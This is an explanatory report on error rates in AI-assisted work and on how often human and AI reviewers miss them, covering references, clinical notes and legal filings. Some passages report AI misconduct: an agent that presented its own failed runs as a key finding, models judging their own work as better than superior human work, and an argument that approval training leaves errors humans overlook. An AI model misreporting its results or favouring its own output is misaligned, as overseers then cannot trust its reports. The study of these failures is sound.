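If k and R were the same at the invented firm, its reviewers would be spending about seven minutes on each memorandum to find 75% of the errors. That would be the right amount if an escape lost the firm 210 minutes. If the true loss is 600 minutes, they should spend about twelve.

The reviewers may know how often the drafts are wrong and still choose seven minutes, because the rest of the cost falls on clients. Reviewers who have too little time for all their documents will also cut their checks short. This is rational under-checking, and reminding reviewers that AI makes mistakes won't change it. The firm would have to give reviewers more time, make checking quicker, or make escaped errors matter to the people who approve the work.

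Survey evidence on how much people check AI output is hard to interpret. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered the question on checking said they checked at least some of the time. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users verified it. Someone who checks one answer in ten could truthfully say that they check AI output or that they trust it without checking. All these figures are also self-reported, and they don't measure what share of errors people catch.

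Over-trust is a different problem, in which the reviewer would check properly if they knew how often the drafts were wrong, but they underestimate the rate. Suppose a reviewer thinks that 1% of drafts are faulty when 10% are. With the figures in the table, this reviewer spends 0.8 minutes on each draft instead of 12.3, and lets through errors in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. The timesheet shows about 12 minutes saved per draft, but after counting the time lost to the extra missed errors, there is a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would have lost only about 7 minutes per draft, so it's much better to overestimate the rate than to underestimate it.

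### What happened when an AI reviewer had the wrong error rate

In October 2026 Lijo tested this on AI reviewers. The drafts were short financial briefs giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and he planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. On those figures, checking all nine lines saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

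In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When they gave it as 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews and let through 9 of the 12 faulty drafts, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, the understated rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later.

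According to the logs, the reviewer missed wrong figures only when it never looked at a line that exposed them. Whenever it looked up such a line, it corrected the figure. Given what it had been told, skipping the check was the right decision, since 3% is below 4.5%.

A warning made little difference. In another 40 reviews, the instructions also said to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 reviews, the reviewer wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Overall, 17.5% of the briefs still went out wrong. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which warnings about misleading descriptions also failed, but removing the descriptions restored detection. So it seems safer to leave a tool's claimed accuracy out of a reviewer's instructions unless someone has audited the claim.

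This small study has one author and used one reviewer model, 40 paired drafts and planted errors, with no human participants. The 95% interval for the increase in escaped errors runs from 10 to 35 points. It is also easier to follow costs stated in a prompt than to weigh a vague risk to a client at the end of a long day.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that better drafts leave the escape rate unchanged. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews, rather than gradually checking more as the rate rose. Nine lookups found every planted error, so none escaped at draft error rates of 10% and above.

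### What experiments on people have found

People with AI can also be faster and more often wrong. The consulting experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on a task that looked like ordinary consulting work. Consultants with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting gave the most wrong answers and were also the fastest, taking 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 30.9 for those with GPT-4 alone and 37.7 for those without AI.

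Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer later took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. That is slightly longer than the whole task took by hand.

We cannot infer the error rates of current models from the experiment, or conclude that the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much. They may have judged its reliability correctly and still checked little, because a wrong answer in an experiment harms no client. Researchers could test these two explanations by telling half the participants how often the model fails on the task, and separately varying how much a right answer is worth to them.

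How a tool presents its evidence also affects which errors people catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers with the source document alone or with additional help. An explanation written by a language model made them accept more answers and miss more errors. A tool that supplied supporting information without recommending a decision made them accept fewer answers, and they tended to reject too many. Participants trusted the explanation no more than the other kinds of help, but seeing it seemed to make them trust the AI that had written the answers.

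The law students in the default-judgment study by Worledge and colleagues, however, did better with an assistant that recommended findings and cited its evidence. A recommendation probably helps when it is usually right and the reader can quickly check the evidence, and does harm when it is persuasive but wrong. People don't always use AI to save time. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues that Lijo summarises, physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case and reasoned somewhat better.

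A reviewer can be sceptical of a draft, verify none of it and still rely on it, much as the AI reviewer did after the warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates scepticism, verification and reliance when it classifies earlier experiments.

### Errors that are missed because they are rare

Even a reviewer who has enough time and the right beliefs will overlook things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. People missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in half the images, and 30% of the time when it was present in 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security staff also miss targets more often when they are rare.

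This resembles the falling detection rates in the table above, but the cause differs. Reviewers in the checking model choose to stop early because another minute of checking isn't worth it, whereas people searching for rare targets miss them even when they want to find them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that in some of these experiments, people had got into the habit of answering "absent" and did so too quickly.

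The effect has been hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms. Rewards can help, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a target's rarity had a stronger effect than its reward when the two conflicted. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test images did no better than having two people read each scan.

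All of this evidence concerns pictures. Reading a memorandum is slower and depends more on knowledge, so the 30% figure may not carry over. It is still a good reason not to test reviewers on a batch in which half the documents are faulty, since they may catch a much larger share of the errors there than in their normal work. Planting one error in every fifty drafts adds only two percentage points to the natural rate of 10%. At that rate, the firm would need 5,000 drafts, or three months of work, to plant 100 errors.

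### Finding out which problem the firm has

To tell these causes apart, the firm can ask reviewers what share of drafts they think are faulty and record which sources they open. It can then tell a random half of the reviewers the error rate found by audit and see whether they check more.

| Cause of the miss | What the test would show | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Rational under-checking | Reviewers estimate the draft error rate correctly but open few sources | More time, quicker checks, and a reason to care about costs that clients bear |
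| Over-trust | Reviewers' estimates are far too low, and they check more after hearing the audited rate | Regular reports of the audited rate for each kind of work |
| Failure of attention | Reviewers open the right source and still pass the error | A separate second reading, or practice batches with feedback |

The right remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors. Giving them more time should help if they check too little because they are busy, but making people slow down did not help them find rare targets in Wolfe's experiments. Telling reviewers the true error rate corrects over-trust, but it could lead them to miss more errors if they had overestimated the rate and were checking more than they needed to.

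A reviewer may also open the right source but not know enough to see the error. The firm can distinguish this from inattention by showing the reviewer the passage afterwards. A reviewer who was inattentive will usually see the error at once, while one who lacks the knowledge may defend the draft.

### Training on human approval

Errors of this last kind may become more common. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human feedback leaves behind the errors people are least likely to notice. The paper is about using AI agents for AI safety research, but its argument applies wherever developers reward a model for work that people approve of.

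When human raters notice an error in an AI model's answer, they mark the answer down, and training makes that kind of error less likely. An error they miss doesn't lower the mark, so training does nothing to discourage it, and may even encourage it if it makes the answer more convincing. The errors that remain will then be mostly ones that raters miss, and reviewers with similar knowledge and habits will probably miss them too.

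This should matter most where human judgement about the work is systematically flawed. Where a test or a proof can settle whether an answer is right, developers can train on that result instead of on human judgement. A client memorandum contains both kinds of work. Anyone can recalculate a total, but it takes judgement to decide whether the writer chose the right comparison. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make some mistakes that no person would, which reviewers don't think to look for. They accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

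In the extreme case, a new model makes none of the errors that the firm's reviewers used to catch, but makes all the others as often as before. The draft error rate falls from 10% to 2.5%, the miss rate rises from 25% to 100%, and the escape rate stays at 2.5%. If the firm tested its reviewers with last year's errors, they would still find 75% of them, and the firm would wrongly estimate an escape rate of about 0.6%. The firm would need a blind audit, by people who know more or have more time than the reviewers, to discover the mistake.

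Bowkis and colleagues support this claim with an argument, not an experiment. A direct test would give tasks with known answers to the same model before and after training on human approval. Reviewers would then check the answers without knowing which version had written them. Both sets of answers would need the same share of errors, so that a difference in error rates did not affect the result. If the argument is right, reviewers should miss a larger share of the errors from the approval-trained version. A third version, given the same amount of training on answers that a computer can check, would help to show whether the difference came from approval training or just from greater ability.

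The known answers could come from work that an expert can judge easily but the reviewers can't, or from finished research too recent for the model to have seen. Bowkis and colleagues suggest both sources for related experiments.

### AI checking AI

Many organisations will want to use another AI model as the reviewer, but models may be lenient towards their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on tests in which the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work. An earlier round of the tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), shows how such a failure might go unnoticed. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a limit on the length of answers, so 22% of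 the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

More capable models are not necessarily fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models favoured their own work no less, and sometimes more. But Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026) found that AI judges only slightly favoured stories from their own model family. Stories have no material errors to overlook, so that result may have little bearing on checking a memorandum. A model's preference for its own work is also harmless when that work is better, so Epoch AI's comparison with superior human work is more worrying.

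A reviewer from a different model family may still miss many errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews of code and analysis by more than one model matched only 56.7% of the planted errors. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and a program decided what counted as a match, so the figure for a current system could well be higher.

Instructions also affect how many errors a reviewer finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older open models found 12.1% of the errors in a set of papers when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when told to verify the content. With the ordinary instructions, neither model ever noticed when a paper gave the wrong direction for a trend.

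Using more models brings limited gains because they tend to overlook the same things. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports on a December study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Even combined, the eight models' reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. As a panel, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as two or three human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. But the study used human reviews as its standard, so it gave the models no credit for problems that only they found.

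The firm can test an AI reviewer on the 100 seeded errors it has already used. Suppose the AI finds 75, as the firm's own reviewers did. If they are the same 75, the AI adds nothing. If its misses are unrelated to the reviewers' misses, it will find about 19 of the 25 they missed, and the escape rate will fall from 2.5% to about 0.6%. The firm should therefore compare AI reviewers by how many of those 25 each one finds. Its own reviewers should also finish their check before they see the AI's verdict, or they may accept a draft because the AI did.

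## Measured error rates in scientific references and clinical notes

Researchers have counted AI errors in scientific references and clinical notes, and they know how many items they checked. The reference audits cover papers already released, so they come close to measuring an escape rate. The largest audit of clinical notes covers drafts that no clinician had yet corrected.

### Using the years before AI as a baseline

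A fabricated reference cites a paper that doesn't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers often post work before peer review, and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals.

The team searched two large databases of academic work for each title, accepting near matches so that a misspelling would not count as a fabrication. This left 4.9% of references unmatched, many because they cited non-academic sources or because the software had misread their titles. Removing the non-academic items with an AI model cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and a second attempt at reading the titles cut it to 1.54%. The team then looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

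Some real papers still had no match, because no database is complete. But the share of unmatched references was fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues took that level as the ordinary error rate and treated any later excess as fabrication.

Suppose, for example, that 1.0% of references were unmatched before AI and 1.4% are now. Out of a million new references, 14,000 have no match. Ordinary failures account for about 10,000 of them, which leaves an estimated 4,000 fabrications. The calculation can't identify which ones are fabricated, and an unmatched reference picked at random is still more likely to be real than fabricated.

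The estimate also assumes that the rate of ordinary failures has not changed. If it had risen to 1.1% because the databases had become slower to list new papers, there would be only 3,000 fabrications. Such a change probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the rise appeared in all four collections, which differ in their fields and file formats. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44).

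These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Main fields | Share of references fabricated | Fabrications that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The monthly counts add up to 12,738. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932, which assumes the August trend continued to the end of the year. Zhao and colleagues think the true number is higher because they looked only for titles that don't exist.

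Even when only a small share of references are fabricated, a much larger share of papers can contain one. The PubMed Central papers had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 14 fabricated references per hundred papers. These are mostly spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. An organisation that audits only its most suspicious documents would therefore miss most errors of this kind.

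Solo authors and small teams had higher rates of fabricated references than large teams. arXiv papers with fabricated references also had less experienced last authors, with 62% fewer earlier publications than the last authors on similar papers without them.

We can't work out a miss rate by comparing these figures with laboratory tests, because nobody knows what share of the references in published papers came from a language model. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that models supplied were fabricated. Without knowing that share, we can't tell how many fabrications authors removed before submitting their papers.

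### What moderation and peer review let through

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were fabricated. But they estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv were in papers that the moderators accepted.

To test whether journals catch fabricated references, the team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and checked their published versions. It found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained after editing and peer review.

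These miss rates describe the whole process, in which perhaps nobody was checking references. arXiv's moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, and they may have removed fabricated references without noticing them when they rejected papers for other faults. Authors revising a preprint may likewise have deleted a fabricated reference along with the paragraph around it. So the share that anyone detected could be well below the 21.2% and 14.7% that disappeared. The journal figure also leaves out preprints that journals turned down.

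Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, mention that the organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, checked the final versions of papers that had passed peer review and found that more than 100 cited nonexistent work. A reviewer who looked up every cited title would probably miss far fewer of these citations.

An organisation that doesn't check references can use the process figures as a rough guide to what its present review misses, but they don't measure how much a reference check would help. To measure that, the organisation would have to seed documents with fabricated references and tell its reviewers to verify every reference.

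Software can help check references, but it raises many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 with problems. If one reference in 250 is fabricated, roughly the arXiv rate, a tool that flags half the sound ones will raise more than 120 false alarms for every fabrication. The test used only three documents, so the rates are rough.

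A fabricated reference can have a working link, so a checker also has to compare its title with that of the linked article. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o, an older model, for references on mental health. The model gave a DOI, the permanent identifier of an article, for 33 of the references it fabricated. Of these DOIs, 21 were valid but led to unrelated articles.

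### A second audit with a much smaller count

Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published another audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covering 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central dated from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025. The rate rose to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

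Both teams found a steep rise from 2024, but their totals differ widely, partly because Zhao and colleagues covered three more collections. The two teams' estimates also differ for PubMed Central alone. At the end of 2025, the *Lancet* audit found a fabrication rate of 51.3 per 10,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues' August rate works out at about 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or 27 times as many.

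One likely reason is that Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, 97.1 million out of about 126 million. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the unchecked references may well contain a higher proportion of fabrications.

The teams also treated doubtful cases in opposite ways. Topaz's team put each suspect reference through several filters to remove false alarms, then searched four databases for it. About 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated but, as Practical Neurology noted, the team did not estimate how many fabrications it had missed. Zhao and colleagues counted the whole excess over the earlier rate of unmatched references, so their count would include any increase in ordinary matching failures.

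The *Lancet* count is therefore best read as a minimum. The other estimate could be too high or too low. Researchers could find out how much of the gap comes from each cause by running both methods on the same references and having people search for every disputed title.

Neither audit proves that AI wrote any particular reference. Topaz's team points out that deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts) may also have contributed.

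Readers can go on relying on a fabricated reference long after someone detects it. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

### Errors in AI-drafted clinical notes

Someone has to check a clinical note against what the doctor and patient said, because there is no database to check it against. Fox and colleagues did this for their 565 notes, which they generated by running 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. The consultations were a mix of recordings of doctors with actors as patients, simulated American appointments, and scenarios the team had written.

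An AI model checked every note twelve times. Eleven of these passes each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the last looked for anything else. Together they flagged 13,678 possible errors. The model rated more than half as unimportant, which left 5,898. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third decided the cases on which they disagreed. After this step, 618 possible errors remained.

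At least one of these appeared in 177 of the notes (31.3%, 95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several passes sometimes found the same error, so the 618 findings represent perhaps 265 distinct errors.

Many of the errors were serious. In one note, the scribe replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the products recorded physical examinations after telephone consultations. Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning that they could plausibly change clinical action or safety. Earlier steps had already removed most of the minor errors, so this proportion doesn't apply to all scribe errors.

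Part of the 31.3% comes from the design of the test, because the products had no patient records to draw on and often made up a name, sex or date. Without those errors the rate is 24.8%. The rate also varied from 43.4% for the recorded British consultations to 13.5% for one set of written scenarios, so a different mix would have given a different average. The team sells tools for evaluating AI, but it has released its findings and method so that others can repeat the audit.

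### How the review standard changes the rate

Fox and colleagues gave a model both a strict and a lenient instruction for reviewing 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes. The share of notes flagged ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the instruction. The lenient instruction was to keep any possible error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

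The lenient review kept every error that the original panel had upheld and added 889 more. The choice of model also mattered. A model from another developer, used alone with the strict instruction, flagged 55% of the notes.

Neither standard quite matches the definition of a material error, because the lenient one includes quibbles that few doctors would return a note for, and the strict one seems to leave out errors that they would return one for. Two clinicians checked samples without knowing the panel's verdicts, and upheld 32 of 33 findings that the panel had accepted. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be genuine. Those 13 came from candidates that the panel had rated as important, and the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown. Still, the share of notes with a material error probably lies between 28% and 97%.

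Judging all the work by one standard makes a comparison fairer, but the result can still depend on the standard chosen. Under the strict instruction, the share of possible errors that reviewers upheld was 4.5 times as large for one product as for another. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio fell to 1.2 and two of the three products swapped ranks. The difference between AI and unaided work could shift in the same way, so it would be sensible to calculate the excess under both standards.

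Fox and colleagues had no doctor-written notes for comparison, but they cite a company's study of its own scribe, which reported invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same appointments. If those figures are right, the AI rate exceeds the physicians' rate by 11 percentage points, about a third of the full AI rate.

### What survives a doctor's signature

No clinician had signed or corrected the notes in the census. Its 31.3% is therefore a draft error rate, not an escape rate.

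Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should follow errors beyond the signed note, because later notes, referrals and orders may repeat them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI scribes had made these errors in health service records. We can't calculate an error rate from such reports without knowing how many notes were checked.

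Studies of live use often rely on doctors to report errors. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They found accidental omissions in 18%. According to Medical Economics (2026), 94.7% of the notes had no serious errors, and doctors signed nearly 15% without any edits. But the physicians could report only the errors they noticed, and the notes they signed without edits may have been correct.

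Edits are also a poor measure of what a reviewer misses. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that, across 200 appointments, clinicians changed facts, such as orders and symptoms, more often than style. To learn which errors they missed, a researcher needs the draft, the finished note and an independent record of the facts.

In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, a study that predates AI scribes, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) checked 217 dictated notes at three stages against their own transcripts of the recordings. They found clinically significant errors in 63.6% of the software's drafts, 14.7% of the notes after a professional transcriptionist had edited them, and 7.8% of the signed notes. If the editing added no new errors, the transcriptionists missed 23% of the faulty notes, and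 the physicians missed 53% of those that were still faulty.

Many drafts contained several errors, so the transcriptionists' miss rate is much lower if we count errors instead of notes. They missed 41 of 468 errors, or 9%.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises newer evidence from a trial at a children's emergency department. Clinicians reviewed 58 discharge documents drafted by an AI model and edited 48. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions, but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations the model had expanded wrongly. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the mistake, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

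| Study | Kind of error | Present before the physician's review | Left afterwards | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Clinically significant errors in dictated notes | 41 | 21 | 51% |
| Trial summarised by Yesil | Unsupported additions | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| Trial summarised by Yesil | Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 16 | 73% |
| *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* | One invented procedure, seen by six physicians | 6 | 1 | 17% |

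The numbers in the children's trial are small, but the difference in miss rates between the two kinds of error is probably real. The 95% intervals are about 7% to 39% for additions and 52% to 87% for abbreviations, so the overall miss rate of 45% is a bad guide to either. Doctors may remember that they didn't apply a splint, whereas a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look like a normal medical phrase.

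None of the final records in the trial had a discrepancy rated as seriously consequential. With only 58 AI-assisted documents, however, the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

Omissions are harder to assess because the reviewer has no sentence to question. The discharge assistant left something out of 6 of its 50 drafts. When the six physicians wrote notes by hand for the same cases, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes. So even if omissions are common in AI drafts, they may add little to the excess escape rate.

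### How far these rates apply to other work

A fabricated reference, like a fabricated legal citation, is among the easiest errors to check for, because a search usually shows whether the source exists. Most errors that could appear in a client memorandum are harder to check for, such as citing a real source that doesn't support the claim.

Zhao and colleagues believe that unsupported claims of this kind are more common than fabricated references, but they did not measure them, and their title search would not detect any of them. People also make mistakes with references. CIDRAP reports that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error, according to reviews cited by Topaz's team. A high error rate in AI-assisted work would therefore not by itself show how many errors AI had added.

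An organisation could find out by adapting the baseline method, taking one random sample of citations from recent documents and another from documents written before it adopted AI. Someone who knows the subject would open each source and judge whether it supports the claim, without knowing which period the citation came from. This is much slower than a database search, and readers will disagree about what counts as support, so the measured error rate will again depend on the standard chosen.

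Zhao and colleagues also expect errors to be more common in legal filings, government reports and clinical documents, which have nothing like a citation index to check against. That is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the rates for scientific references. We also can't tell from those rates whether unsupported claims in science are rising or falling, because a model that searches the web may cite only real papers and still misdescribe their findings. If an organisation checks only that its sources exist, its measured error rate could fall almost to zero while its clients receive as many unsupported claims as before.

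## What court records of fabricated citations show

Zhao and colleagues could estimate a rate for scientific references because they started with a large collection of papers, most of which were sound. The best-known evidence on court filings starts from known errors instead. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about material that generative AI made up, usually citations to cases that don't exist. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the list had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026. Six weeks earlier it had 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI.

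These numbers are a minimum count of the errors that somebody noticed. The list is also a good source of realistic mistakes for error seeding. But it can't provide an escape rate, because nobody knows how many filings people checked or how many errors they missed.

### What gets onto the list

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. He includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, but leaves out fake citations that have nothing to do with AI. He finds the decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags them.

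Each entry is a decision, not a filing or an error. A decision may concern one invented case or six, and the same dispute can appear more than once.

The list also overrepresents errors that are easy to establish. Of the 50 newest entries in a version from late January 2026, 47 involved fabricated cases and 16 involved a misrepresented source (some involved both). Somebody has to read a real case to find out that a lawyer has misdescribed it. If unsupported claims outnumber invented citations in law, as Zhao and colleagues believe they do in science, most of the errors are of a type that rarely reaches the list.

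### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Most entries involve people who represent themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in June 2026 they made up about 60% of the US cases, and lawyers about 40%. In a British collection of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents, 64 involved people or companies without a lawyer, 18 involved lawyers, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that these figures can't show which group makes more errors.

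*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that 16.8% of US federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding those from prisoners, had a party without a lawyer. If such cases produce 60% of the entries, they produce about seven times as many per case as other cases. Part of that difference may come from detection, because a self-represented person often faces an opposing lawyer with the databases to look up every citation, and Shah and Levy note that judges give these cases extra attention. The 60% also includes state courts, where far more people represent themselves.

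The lawyers' cases are the most relevant to an employer. If lawyers' share is still 40%, they account for roughly 600 of the 1,492 US decisions. This count doesn't show how often law firms file fabricated citations, because the number of filings that lawyers drafted with AI is unknown.

### How the count can rise while errors fall

Several things have to happen before a faulty filing adds an entry to the list. As a rough formula:

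entries = faulty filings × share noticed × share a judge writes about × share published × share the compiler finds

Suppose there are 1,000 faulty filings in a year. Courts notice 40% of them and mention half of those in written decisions. 80% of the decisions appear online, and the compiler finds 75% of these, so the list grows by 120. The next year there are 800 faulty filings, but judges have become more alert and notice 60%. If the other rates stay the same, the list grows by 144, a fifth more than the year before, even though the number of faulty filings fell by a fifth.

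All these shares have probably changed since 2023, and so has the use of AI. In a Law360 Pulse survey described in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Self-representation has also grown, after two decades at about 11% of federal civil cases. *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar increase among plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%.

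Courts have also begun to check citations more closely. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require people who file documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, a court asked all parties to flag one another's citation errors, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

The number of recorded cases depends heavily on how easy a court's decisions are to find, and federal decisions are easier to find than state ones. UNC Law Library reports that about 720 of the 1,058 US cases on Charlotin's list in June 2026, or 68%, came from federal courts. Yet state courts handle over 90% of civil litigation. Lawyers and litigants in state courts may write fewer briefs full of citations, but it is hard to believe that they make only a third of the errors.

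The count also depends on a few people's spare time. One contributor, Jesse Schaefer, is the named source for ten of the 50 January entries. The commercial databases Lexis and Westlaw attach warnings to decisions that discuss fake citations. In early June they had 889 and 797 such decisions respectively, both fewer than Charlotin's US count for the same week. Somebody could use the overlap between the three lists to estimate how many published decisions all of them had missed, but the estimate would still exclude errors that no court wrote about.

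### Whether errors fell in 2026

Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Some of the fall will disappear as older decisions are added to the list. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 on 29 December 2025. If the quarterly figures cover the whole list, the November 2026 total includes about 944 decisions from before 2026, so the count for those years grew by a third after they ended. The third-quarter figure needs to grow by only 23% to match the current first-quarter figure.

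Evidence is mixed on whether better models explain the rest. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About a quarter of those from the GPT-3.5 models were fabricated or had the wrong case name. The share fell to 1.23% in a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also included more citations per document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check.

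This experiment ended before the 2026 models came out, so Charlotin may well be right about them. But the rise between 2024 and 2025 is a good reason not to assume that each new model fabricates less than the last. A fall in the count could also mean that judges have stopped writing about errors they now consider routine.

### The missing denominator

Estimating how often filings contain fabricated citations requires a sample that wasn't chosen for its errors. Shah and Levy have such a sample, though they used it to answer a different question. They randomly selected 1,600 federal civil complaints from a free archive, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026, and ran them through a program that detects AI-written text. The program flagged only one of the 800 complaints filed before or shortly after ChatGPT's release, 1.0% of those from 2023, and 18.0% of those from early 2026.

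With 200 complaints, the 95% interval for the 2026 figure is about 13% to 24%. The true share could be higher, because the program probably misses some heavily edited AI text. More importantly, the program detects AI text, not errors. Complaints mainly set out facts and claims and may not cite any cases. Fabricated citations tend to come later, in briefs and motions.

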